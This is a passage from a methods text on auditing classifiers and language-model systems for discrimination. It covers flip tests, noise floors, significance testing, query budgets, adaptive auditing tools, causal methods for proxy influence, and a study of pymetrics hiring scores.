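Researchers disagree about how to treat a flip that occurs only on an impossible profile. One view is that the flip is an accident of training and affects nobody. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls it "inherently misleading" to change some of a person's inputs and then apply a model trained on ordinary data. Its example is a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. Changing one input alone almost always produces a case that the model could never have learned about. Cooper and Bousdira similarly say that a classifier's output for an impossible input can be considered undefined.

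Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend using unrealistic profiles to learn how a particular model works. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default and ranked each applicant's inputs in two ways, one that broke the correlations between inputs and one that preserved them. Then they set the highest-ranked inputs to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that broke the correlations, because that method assigned importance only to inputs the model used.

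Preserving correlations can itself mislead. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but the method that preserved correlations still gave it some of the credit because it is related to the model's inputs. An auditor who applied this method to a sensitive attribute could accuse an operator of using a field that the classifier never received. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on the purpose, and they prefer to preserve correlations when the goal is to learn about the world, such as finding which genes affect a patient's response to a drug. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

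For an attribute probe, much of the disagreement disappears once the tester says exactly what the flip is supposed to prove. If a system always gives the same answer to the same profile, and the tester has ruled out errors and defaults, even an impossible profile can prove that the output depends on a field. The employee with no sex proves that the bonus model uses the "male" field, but not that the model treats any man or woman unfairly, and in that example it treats neither unfairly.

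Profiles that are rare but realistic deserve more weight than unrealistic ones. Young people with high incomes make up only 0.5% of the lender's applicants, but whether they get a loan depends on which of the three rules the lender uses. Dismissing every unusual profile would leave out the people most affected by the choice of rule.

A flip on an impossible profile is best treated as a lead to investigate. The tester can correct the contradictory fields one at a time in both the original and the flipped copy until both describe people who could exist, then submit them again. If the decisions still differ, the difference could affect a real applicant.

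## Query counts, random variation and cost

Every flip, correction and resubmission uses a query, so a tester has to plan how many to send. Suppose there are $n$ base profiles and several attributes to flip one at a time, and attribute $j$ has $v_j$ possible values. Each base profile already has one value of every attribute, so it needs one unchanged submission and $v_j - 1$ edited copies for each attribute. If the tester submits every version $r$ times,

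$$\text{queries} = n \times \left(1 + \sum_j (v_j - 1)\right) \times r$$

With 500 base profiles and five attributes that have 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6 possible values, changing one attribute at a time takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 14 versions of each profile, including the original. Running each version three times brings the total to 21,000 queries. Testing every combination of values would take 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 versions of each profile, or 180,000 queries before any repeats.

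Single flips can miss attributes that matter only together. A tester who suspects one pair can cross just those two attributes instead of running all 360 versions. Crossing the five-value attribute with the six-value one adds 4 × 5 = 20 versions per profile, for a total of 51,000 queries with three repeats.

Free-text profiles require more versions because the same attribute can be expressed in many ways. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of demographic cues in anonymised résumés, used 20 base résumés. Each had one version without cues and 30 with them, one for each combination of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, three levels of explicitness and two wordings. The total was 20 × 31 = 620 résumés for a single attribute.

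The number of repeats, $r$, is the easiest part of the formula to change. If a system always gives the same answer to the same profile, the tester can set $r$ to 1 and use the 21,000 queries on 1,500 base profiles instead of 500. Even if the answers vary, adding profiles usually gives a better estimate of the average effect than adding repeats, because it averages out differences between profiles as well as random variation. The tester still needs some repeats to measure how much the answers vary and to make claims about a particular profile.

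### Measuring the noise floor

An identical pair is two copies of the same profile, submitted separately as a control. The noise floor for decisions is the share of identical pairs that get different answers. If a system approves a profile with probability $p$, two submissions disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A tester who submits the profile $R$ times and gets $k$ approvals can estimate this by counting the pairs of submissions that disagree:

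$$\text{estimated floor} = \frac{k(R-k)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If a classifier approves the same profile in seven of ten submissions, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of submissions disagree, or 47%. Averaging this rate over many profiles gives the noise floor for the whole test, which is the disagreement expected from random variation alone.

*Instability Floors* measured random variation in a language model's clinical decisions. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no outcomes. The answers differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons between runs of the same case, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution about controlled drugs, for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a tester can't rely on a rate from someone else's test.

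The noise floor also depends on a model's settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models the researchers ran locally always gave the same answer when a query was repeated, but a model hosted by a provider still sometimes changed its answer. Taking the majority of five answers reduced the main model's noise floor by 39%. However, if the operator queries the model only once per case, a tester who takes majorities measures a more consistent system than the one people face.

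Classifiers for tabular data usually give the same output for the same input, but the services built around them may not. A price can change with the date, an operator may run two versions at once, and two recruitment platforms have given inconsistent scores to identical CVs. Testers also can't easily show that the noise floor, the rate at which identical profiles get different results, is zero. If 100 identical pairs all agree, the true floor could still be as high as 3%, so a 1% flip rate after changing a sensitive feature could be noise.

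A tester can check a small flip rate with fewer queries by resubmitting only the pairs that flipped. If 12 pairs flipped, sending both profiles in each pair five more times takes 120 queries. The tester should count only the new answers, since the pairs were selected because their original answers differed. If a pair flips again all five times, random variation is unlikely to be the cause.

A noise floor measured only on the original profiles can hide a real effect. Suppose a system approves an applicant 60% of the time with the original attribute and 80% of the time after the flip. Two submissions of the original get different decisions 48% of the time, but an original and a flipped copy get different decisions only 44% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8). The flip rate is below the original's noise floor even though the flip raises approval by 20 percentage points. The tester therefore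 has to repeat some flipped copies too, and compare the flip rate with the average of the two noise floors, which is 40% here (the mean of 48% and 32%).

For text, resubmitting the same words may be too weak a control, because a model can react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence, 14.1% of the answers changed. They also repeated an earlier study of bias in treatment decisions, using paraphrases that changed about as much text as the demographic edits did. Only 5 of 120 tests found a demographic effect significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

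This is a good reason not to attribute the whole 14.9% to gender, but it is weaker evidence that gender has no effect. For a yes-or-no answer, the flip rate exceeds the noise floor only by the square of the change in the probability of "yes". A nine-point change therefore adds only about 0.8 points, which is the difference between the 14.9% flip rate and the 14.1% noise floor. Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias when they tested for direction instead, on a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies.

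### Random order and updates during the test

Suppose a tester submits all the originals on Monday and all the flipped copies on Tuesday, and overnight the operator installs a model that approves five percentage points fewer applicants. The results will show a five-point difference that the attribute did not cause. To prevent this, the tester can submit the two halves of each pair close together, choose at random which half goes first, and spread the pairs over the test period in random order. Updates, busy periods and price changes then affect both halves equally on average.

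Putting several profiles in one request to a language model saves queries, but the model may favour whichever comes first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared this position effect with racial effects in hiring tests of three language models, and concluded that features of the test can matter as much as demographics. Combining profiles may also make the test easier for the model to recognise. When the researchers presented the comparison openly, all three models classified it as a fairness test every time. When they presented one profile at a time, the models did so in 10%, 44% and 96% of cases.

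Some systems let the tester set the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used the same seed for both halves of each pair, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison. The researchers also saved every exchange before extracting the answers, so they could have corrected an extraction mistake without running new queries.

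*Silent Updates* (2026) uses the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves. The change can be outside the model, such as a new safety filter or a new rule for routing requests between models, so an unchanged model name is weak evidence that the system is the same.

A tester can detect updates by resubmitting a fixed set of control profiles every day. Suppose the decisions on about 5 of 100 control profiles normally change from one day to the next. If 25 change on the eighth day and about 5 on the ninth, the operator probably updated the system on the eighth. The tester should then analyse pairs from before and after the update separately, and discard any pair with one profile submitted before it and the other after.

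Profiles close to the decision threshold make the best controls, because even a small update to the classifier can change their results. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Its method, B3IT, finds inputs for which a model's top answers are almost equally likely, then checks whether the distribution of answers changes. It detected changes about as well as methods that have more access to the model, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best black-box method. A tester who has a copy of the model a provider says it uses can compare the service's answers with the copy's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this with few paid queries and is designed to work even if the provider substitutes another model for only some requests.

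### Bounds and paired tests

Even if no decision flips, the tester can put an upper limit on the flip rate. If the true flip rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent profiles is $(1-f)^n$. For 300 profiles, this chance falls to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If none of 300 profiles flips, the flip rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The limit is approximately $3/n$ for $n$ profiles, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 profiles. A flip rate of 1% would still affect 1,000 of 100,000 applicants. The limit applies only to the population from which the tester drew the profiles at random. If the tester wrote the 300 profiles by hand, the calculation gives no limit for real applicants.

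If some decisions flip, the next step is to check whether they flip mostly in one direction. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, marking the applicant as a member of a group turns 30 approvals into refusals and 12 refusals into approvals. McNemar's test uses only these 42 pairs. If membership made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ flips against the group and $c$ in its favour,

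$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{42} \approx 7.7$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven is 0.8%. The net loss is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.1.

*Instability Floors* points out that McNemar's test works for systems whose answers vary, even if each version of a profile is submitted only once, because random flips are equally likely in either direction. Like the signed flip rate, the test misses effects that cancel out. If a system always gives the same answer to the same profile, a single flip already proves reliance, and the test instead shows whether the net effect probably extends to the population from which the sample was drawn.

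Random variation makes a test more expensive. If $\psi$ is the share of pairs that will disagree and $\delta$ is the net effect the tester wants to detect, an 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\psi}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. For the example above, with $\psi = 0.042$ and $\delta = 0.018$, this is about 1,000 pairs. If random variation raises the share of disagreeing pairs to 15%, detecting the same effect takes about 3,600. The tester can also turn the formula round to calculate the smallest effect that an affordable sample could detect. The pain study reports this minimum detectable effect alongside its results, which helps readers tell a test that found no effect from one that was too small to find it.

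For scores, the tester subtracts each original's score from its flipped copy's score and checks whether the average difference $\bar{d}$ is far enough from zero. With $s_d$ as the standard deviation of the differences,

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a classifier scores 400 pairs of profiles on a 100-point scale, and the differences within pairs average −1.2 points with a standard deviation of 8. Then $t = -1.2/0.4 = -3$, which is strong evidence of an effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the tester ignores the pairing, the same data give a $t$ of only −0.85. Pairing removes the differences between strong and weak applicants, which are much larger than the effect.

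### Many attributes and shared base profiles

Testing every alternative value of five attributes with 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6 values takes 13 comparisons with the original values. If none of the changes has an effect and the tests are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level ($1 - 0.95^{13}$).

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.38% here. The 30-to-12 result, which has a probability of 0.8%, would no longer count as significant if it were one of these 13 tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports such a case. For one of its three models, the 95% interval for the difference between Black and white applicants' ratings ran from 0.01 to 0.13 standard deviations, which excludes zero, but the difference was not significant after correction.

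The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The tester sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/m$, and reports that result and all those before it. Suppose the smallest of the 13 values are 0.1%, 0.6% and 1%, and the rest are above 5%. The limits for the first three are 0.38%, 0.77% and 1.15%, so all three pass, whereas Bonferroni would keep only the first. The tester accepts that up to 5% of the reported findings may be false on average. Yashwant and colleagues use this correction for their résumé test. They add that the method still needs repeated trials before outsiders rely on its results, for example in court.

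Queries that share a base profile are not independent. Suppose the system always gives the same output for the same input, and the tester runs the 1,000 pairs three times. The tester counts 90 flips against the group and 36 in its favour, and McNemar's statistic rises from 7.7 to 23.1, although the repeats add no information. The simplest remedy is to combine all the repeats of a pair into one result before testing.

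A bootstrap can handle more complicated designs. The tester draws 500 base profiles at random from the original 500, allowing the same one to appear several times, and takes every query that belongs to each. The tester calculates the effect in this new sample, then repeats the whole process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The pain study resampled whole cases in this way. The method still needs a reasonable number of base profiles. The 620 résumés in *Beyond the Name* come from only 20 base profiles, so they contain much less information than 620 independent résumés would.

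### When only the decision is visible

A tester who sees only labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", misses most small score shifts because few of them move a score across the decision threshold. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, measures based on the full probabilities had far more statistical power than the flip rate.

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attribute lowers every score by 0.02. A tester who can see scores will notice the drop in every pair, but a tester who sees only labels will notice it only when the original score is less than 0.02 above the threshold, or in about 4 of 200 pairs. If none of the 200 test profiles scores in that range, no labels will change.

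If the system is consistent and a higher income never hurts an applicant, the tester can recover some of the lost information by changing income until the decision changes. Suppose the turning point lies between €20,000 and €84,000. The tester submits the profile with an income of €52,000, the middle value, keeps the half of the range that contains the turning point, and repeats. Seven queries narrow the range to €500. With another seven for the flipped copy, the tester can estimate how much more a non-citizen, for example, must earn to get the same loan. But the tester has to check that the incomes remain plausible for the rest of the profile.

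### Choosing queries as the answers arrive

A fixed plan uses as many queries on easy questions as on hard ones. Adaptive methods decide what to submit next, or when to stop, based on the classifier's outputs so far.

Themis, the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, submits random profiles and updates the margin of error as it goes. If $p$ is the share of profiles whose decision has changed so far, $r$ the number of profiles and $z$ a constant for the chosen confidence level,

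$$\text{margin of error} = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

Themis stops when the margin is small enough. For a margin of five percentage points with 99% confidence ($z \approx 2.58$), it needs about 660 profiles if half of them flip, but only about 130 if 5% do. The formula fails when no profile has flipped, because it then gives a margin of zero for any number of profiles. Themis's minimum sample size keeps it from stopping immediately, but a tester who has seen no flips should rely on the $3/n$ limit instead.

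Themis also stores every answer and reuses it when another test needs the same profile. This saves queries only if the system is consistent. Because Themis never submits the same profile twice, the tester has to measure the noise floor separately.

The number of tests falls most when the tester wants to find every set of attributes with a causal discrimination score above some limit. Since adding an attribute can't lower a set's score, Themis can skip every set that includes race once race alone exceeds the limit. This pruning doesn't help a tester interested in a single attribute. With a limit of 75%, Galhotra and colleagues found that pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 148 for attribute flips and 2,849 for gaps between groups, but a few extreme cases dominate these averages. The geometric means, which are less sensitive to extremes, are 26.4 and 151. For flips,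 the factor ranged from 1.2 to 735 and was largest for programs that discriminated heavily.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for language models that estimates the difference in AUC between two groups, not the effect of flipping an attribute. A group's AUC is the probability that the system scores a random positive case from that group, such as a toxic comment, higher than a random negative one.

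BAFA starts with a few queries and trains two small language models to reproduce the scores it receives. One model makes the gap between the groups as large as those scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA then queries the classifier on the texts that the two models score most differently, retrains both models and repeats until the range is narrow.

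The researchers tested BAFA on about 50,000 online comments (CivilComments), using a toxicity classifier that they had deliberately biased, and on 50,000 short biographies (Bias-in-Bios), using GPT-4.1-mini to guess occupations. The table gives the number of queries before the average error fell below 0.02:

| Method | CivilComments | Bias-in-Bios |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified random sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
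| BAFA's two models, but random queries | 457 | 512 |
| Full BAFA | 144 | 340 |

BAFA needed about 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on the comments and about 5 times fewer on the biographies. Most of the reduction comes from the two models, not the choice of queries. With a looser target of 0.05, the advantage is smaller. BAFA needed 80 queries on the comments, compared with 452 for stratified sampling, and 148 on the biographies, compared with 212.

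An auditor might not achieve these savings. The researchers could tell when the error fell below 0.02 because they knew the true gap. An auditor has only the range between the two models, which contained the true gap only 33% of the time on the biographies. The gap there was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. BAFA also requires the correct answer for every text, which a tester with invented profiles may not have.

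A system can also fail a flip test without having an AUC gap. If it subtracts ten points from every woman's score, the order among women stays the same, and so does their AUC, but an attribute flip would reveal the penalty.

ALeBi, the method in Ajarra and Basu's *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), estimates the largest difference in approval rates between any two of several groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the answer gives only the differences between their results. ALeBi keeps a collection of functions, called bias probes, that could explain the answers so far, and chooses queries on which these functions disagree. Because the people in a query can differ in many ways besides their group, this method too measures group gaps rather than direct reliance.

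Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on data about criminal defendants, German borrowers and students, with two groups of defendants and four of borrowers. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi generally had a much smaller error than sampling each group directly. Methods that try to reconstruct the whole classifier sometimes succeeded, and then had almost no error. Ajarra and Basu don't give a single figure for the queries saved. With four groups, a tester using an ordinary service would need four submissions for each of ALeBi's queries, so 1,000 queries could mean 4,000 submissions.

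ALeBi's main advantage may be that it resists manipulation. An operator might falsify some answers to hide a gap, so a modified version sends several similar queries and takes the most common answer. In one test on the defendants' data, falsifying answers with a probability of 40% raised this version's error only from 0.019 to 0.021.

### Searching the model itself

A black-box tester can't prove that a classifier never uses an attribute without trying every possible input, but someone with access to the model's internals can sometimes prove it mathematically. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes a tool for this called PyFair. It joins two copies of a neural network, which receive the same non-sensitive inputs but may receive different sensitive attributes. The combined network outputs 1 if the two copies disagree. PyFair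 runs an example through it, records the conditions that determined the example's path, and uses a solver to find an input that would take a different path. If PyFair exhausts every path without finding a disagreement, changing only the sensitive attributes never changes the original network's decision.

PyFair found a discriminatory pair in 15 of 17 networks, taking between 10 seconds and more than 11 hours for each. Proving that no such pair exists was harder. Huang and colleagues made five networks fair by cutting the connections from the sensitive attribute, but PyFair verified only two of them within 30 minutes, one in 40 seconds and the other in just under 30 minutes.

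A search like this can find cases that sampling misses. One network changed its decision for 9.33% of sampled inputs when the sensitive attribute changed. Three retraining methods lowered this rate to between 1% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in every retrained network. The drop in the sampled rate measures how much retraining reduced the problem, even though these pairs prove that it remains.

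For models made of decision trees, a solver can also calculate how common flips are. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses the fact that such a model divides all possible inputs into boxes and gives the same output throughout each one. Its tool compares boxes to narrow down the share of inputs whose decision could change, until it has the exact figure. The tool succeeded in all 25 of its main tests, in an average of 131 seconds. But the models tested had 50 trees with up to three splits in a row, while Rotterdam's had 500 trees with up to nine. Like the causal discrimination score, the result counts every possible input equally.

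### Money, time, accounts and labour

Whether the 21,000 queries are practical depends on the tester's access to the classifier. At one query per second they take just under six hours, and at one cent each they cost $210. If a person has to enter each query in a web form, at three minutes per submission, the work takes 1,050 hours, or about half a year full-time. If the website allows ten submissions per account, the tester also needs 2,100 accounts, each perhaps with its own email address or telephone number.

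Adaptive methods are therefore most useful where each query takes a lot of money or labor. On the biographies, BAFA needed about 1,400 fewer queries than stratified sampling. At one cent per query, that saves $14, but a full BAFA run needed roughly four to six hours on a powerful graphics processor and someone who could set it up. If each query took three minutes of manual work, the same reduction would save 70 hours. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the computing BAFA requires conflicts with their aim of helping independent auditors with few resources.

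Preparing the profiles can take longer than submitting them. For *Beyond the Name*, researchers wrote 20 résumés that each met all the mandatory requirements of a job and 80% to 90% of the desirable ones, then wrote two independent versions of the demographic cues. Someone also has to find the rules that link fields, check the edited copies and read the answers that a program can't interpret. Adding repeats takes less work, which may tempt a tester to use too few base profiles.

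A tester with a small budget can start with a pilot to measure the noise floor and find the attributes that seem to matter. The main test should then use new profiles, because an attribute that stood out in the pilot may have done so by chance. If the system always gives the same result for the same profile, an outsider using a web form can test a two-value attribute by submitting 300 random profiles twice, once with each value. These 600 submissions take about 30 hours of work. If the decision never changes within a pair, that is enough to put an upper limit of about 1% on the flip rate.

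## Sensitive attributes that act through other inputs

A classifier that never receives an applicant's gender gives the same decision to two profiles that differ only in gender, no matter how many such pairs the tester sends. It can still produce very different results for men and women. Rule A at the moving company uses only lifting ability, so its flip rate for gender is zero, but it approves 60% of the men and 20% of the women.

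Flipping the gender field can't detect this because it leaves every other input unchanged. As in Rotterdam, the raw gap combines the effects of the gender field and of other differences between men and women. Here the gender field has no effect, so the whole gap comes from the other differences.

Leaving a sensitive attribute out of the inputs can even strengthen its association with the prediction. When Datta and colleagues removed gender from one classifier that predicted arrests, the correlation between gender and the prediction rose slightly, from 0.247 to 0.260.

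Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) call this indirect influence in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*. Their example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which are closely linked to race in a segregated city. A tester who suspects a proxy can change it directly, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's language variables. Changing a postcode this way shows whether it matters, but not how much of its effect comes from the information it carries about race. The method also misses any proxy the tester hasn't thought of.

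### Removing what predicts the attribute

Adler and colleagues alter the other inputs until they no longer reveal the sensitive attribute, then check how much worse the classifier performs. For sex, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Collect real records that state each person's sex.
2. For each numerical field, such as lifting ability, rank the women among women and the men among men.
3. Give the woman and the man at each rank the same new value, halfway between their old ones. (With more than two groups, use the median of the groups' values.)
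4. For each field with categories, such as occupation, move as few people as possible until women and men have the same share in every category.
5. Submit the altered records to the unchanged classifier and subtract its new accuracy from its old accuracy.

An attribute such as age first has to be divided into bands, which then serve as the groups. To check that the alteration worked, the tester can train a program to guess sex from the altered records and calculate its balanced error rate:

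$$\text{balanced error rate} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of women misclassified} + \text{share of men misclassified}\right)$$

Pure guessing gives 50%, so a rate close to that means that little information about sex is left.

Suppose lifting ability at the moving company follows a bell curve of the same width for each sex. The procedure moves the women's curve up and the men's down until they coincide, and about 38% of each group can then lift 40 kilograms. About 18 of the 100 women gain approval and 22 of the 100 men lose it, so rule A changes 40 of its 200 decisions. Within each sex, stronger people still rank above weaker ones. Replacing lifting ability with random values would also remove the link with gender, but it would destroy the information about who can lift a sofa.

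Adler and colleagues built a dataset containing a row number, its double and its negative, so all three fields held the same information. A decision tree trained on these data used only the row number. Shuffling either of the other two fields therefore had no effect, but removing everything that predicted either field lowered the tree's accuracy from 100% to 53%, close to chance.

They also tested a decision tree that predicted income from census data. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Shuffling sex or race changed essentially no predictions. Removing the information about sex from all the fields changed 13% of predictions, and removing the information about race changed 8%.

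The 13% can't all be attributed to sex. The same procedure changed 17% of predictions when applied to a census survey weight, which the other inputs could barely predict. Some of the changes probably come from the disturbance to the records, especially for a field with many bands. A sensible control, similar to an identical pair, is to give everyone a random two-valued label, remove the information about that label and count how many predictions change.

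The procedure also alters each field separately, so combinations of fields can still reveal the attribute. Suppose equal shares of women and men work part-time, and equal shares have children, but nearly all the part-time parents are women. The procedure would leave both fields unchanged, even though together they reveal a lot about sex.

### Finding the input that produces the gap

An operator who wants to reduce a gap needs to know which input to examine. Datta and colleagues apply QII to the gap itself. Their measure of group disparity is

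$$Q = \left|P(d = 1 \mid \text{woman}) - P(d = 1 \mid \text{man})\right|$$

and an input's influence is again the drop in $Q$ after a random redraw. At the moving company, redrawing gender leaves rule A's gap at 40 percentage points, so gender has no influence on it. After a redraw of lifting ability, everyone has a 40% chance of approval and the gap disappears, so lifting ability accounts for all 40 points.

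In the census data, marital status affected the gap between men and women more than any other input, including sex. Redrawing marital status narrowed the gap by about 9 percentage points, while redrawing sex narrowed it by about 7.

A proxy for a sensitive attribute can also reduce the gap between groups. When the researchers redrew drug history in the arrest data, the gap between racial groups in the classifier's decisions widened by 8 points, even though drug history was correlated with race. Deleting every input correlated with race could therefore make the outcomes less equal.

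The relationship field in the census data is harder to interpret. Redrawing it widened the gap between the sexes by 9 points, about as much as the gap narrowed when marital status was redrawn. But the field contains "husband" and "wife", so much of this effect may come from impossible profiles, such as a woman listed as a husband. The tester also has to redraw overlapping inputs together, as with the two nationality fields.

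The method needs real records and each person's group, which may not be among the classifier's inputs. Publishing the results can threaten the privacy of people in small groups. Datta and colleagues calculated how much random noise they would have to add to the results to protect individuals. The noise was negligible for large groups, but for a group of 311 people in the census data it would have made the result useless about 8% of the time.

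### Following a change through a causal graph

Redrawing one input on its own ignores how people's characteristics depend on each other. If someone moves house, their commute changes too. Mazhar and Galhotra use this example in *CAFÉ* to explain a method that carries such changes through to the other inputs. They designed it to test machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular information from a trained model. In their example, a lender bans the use of applicants' precise locations and removes them from its model, but the model still receives commuting distance, which the lender computes from location.

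The tester first draws a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In this example, an arrow runs from location to commuting distance. Income is associated with location only because something else affects both, so it gets no arrow from location and stays fixed. The tester then uses real records to estimate how each field depends on the fields whose arrows point to it.

Suppose people in the town centre typically commute 10 kilometres and people in a suburb 25. An applicant who lives in the centre commutes 12 kilometres, two more than is typical. If the tester moves this applicant to the suburb, the method sets the commute to 27 kilometres, which is still two more than is typical there.

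CAFÉ can then make three comparisons for each person. Let $M$ be the model's output, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the two values of the attribute:

$$\text{direct influence} = M(x_1^{\text{only}}) - M(x_0^{\text{only}})$$

$$\text{total influence} = M(x_1^{\text{all}}) - M(x_0^{\text{all}})$$

$$\text{single-path influence} = \left[M(x_1^{\text{path}}) - M(x_0^{\text{path}})\right] - \text{direct influence}$$

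In the "only" versions, the tester changes only the attribute. In the "all" versions, the tester also updates every field downstream of it, and in the "path" versions, just the downstream fields along one chain of arrows. If the lender's model adds 0.4 risk points per kilometre of commuting distance and doesn't take location as an input, the move to the suburb has a direct influence of zero and a total influence of 15 × 0.4 = 6 points, all through commuting distance.

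Paths can cancel out, just as flips can. In one of Mazhar and Galhotra's tests, one path had an influence of +0.53 and another had −0.50, so the total was small. A tester who looked only at the total would have thought the model barely relied on the attribute.

The main tests of CAFÉ used two published artificial networks with known true influences. On each network, CAFÉ flagged all 60 models that still depended on the attribute and none of the 15 that didn't. Flipping only the attribute showed no influence in any model retrained without the attribute's column, although 84% of the influence remained on one network and 93% on the other. On real census data, CAFÉ estimated that a model retrained without the sex column kept 94% of sex's influence, because it still received the labels "husband" and "wife".

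No one knows the correct graph for the census data, so no one can check the 94% figure. Mazhar and Galhotra supplied only an order (demographics, education, family status, employment, then hours and capital) and let every field affect all later ones. A full audit of 240 profiles on the artificial networks took 6,240 to 31,200 queries, though detecting influence alone takes far fewer.

### Disagreement about the graph

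Suppose a lender's classifier uses postcodes. One analyst draws a causal diagram with an arrow from race to postcode, because discrimination in the housing market affects where people can live. Another leaves the arrow out, arguing that people inherit both their race and their neighbourhood from their parents. The first analyst will find that race influences the lender's decisions and the second will find that it doesn't, even though they use the same classifier and records. More queries can't settle the disagreement, because it's about the world outside the classifier.

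Changing someone's race is also ambiguous. Someone who had been a different race from birth might have had different schooling, work history and savings, but all of these would stay the same if the only change were how a lender perceives the applicant today.

Mazhar and Galhotra reply that every test for indirect influence depends on causal assumptions, and that a declared graph at least lets people inspect them. They recommend including doubtful arrows, since in their experiments extra arrows caused false alarms but never hid a real problem. One wrong arrow made CAFÉ flag 93% of the clean models on one network and 80% on the other. A developer checking its own model can easily investigate a false alarm. For an outside auditor, a false alarm is much more serious, because publishing it would wrongly accuse the operator. Leaving out an arrow can cause CAFÉ to miss a real problem, since it doesn't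 test paths that the graph omits.

People who agree on the graph may still disagree about which paths are unfair. CAFÉ treats every path as forbidden, which makes sense when the goal is to remove a sensitive attribute's influence from a model completely. But a moving company could reasonably defend the path from gender to hiring through lifting ability, while it would struggle to defend one through marital status. Single-path influence can measure the two paths separately, but someone still has to decide which is acceptable.

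| Method | Needed beyond query access | Causal assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Nothing | None, but it detects only direct reliance |
| Removing what predicts the attribute | Real records with the attribute, and correct answers if the tester measures accuracy | None, so it can't separate cause from association |
| QII on group disparity | Real records with each person's group | None about how people's characteristics affect each other |
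| CAFÉ | Real records with the attribute | A causal graph, or at least an order of the fields |
| Comparing real outcomes | Real decisions with each person's group, but no queries | None, so it doesn't identify the cause |

### Four million job applications

Comparing real outcomes is the simplest of these methods, but researchers rarely get the data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications that the hiring vendor pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people had applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability, and a model scored each application from the applicant's gameplay. The models did not receive race as an input, so a tester could not have probed them by changing a race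 field.

The researchers used the four-fifths rule, a standard from US employment guidelines. They divided each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group and reported adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio is 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3), so every group passes. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

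But an applicant applies for a particular job, and pooling can hide differences between jobs. In this invented example, the ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

Job A fails the rule, but the pooled figures pass easily because Job B offsets most of the gap. Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and, after correcting for testing many positions, found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Without the correction, the share for Black applicants is 17.6%. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering.

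The positions with adverse impact also attracted more than their share of applications. They received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, almost 40,000 in total. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed. Synthetic profiles can't provide these numbers because they contain no information about who applies where.

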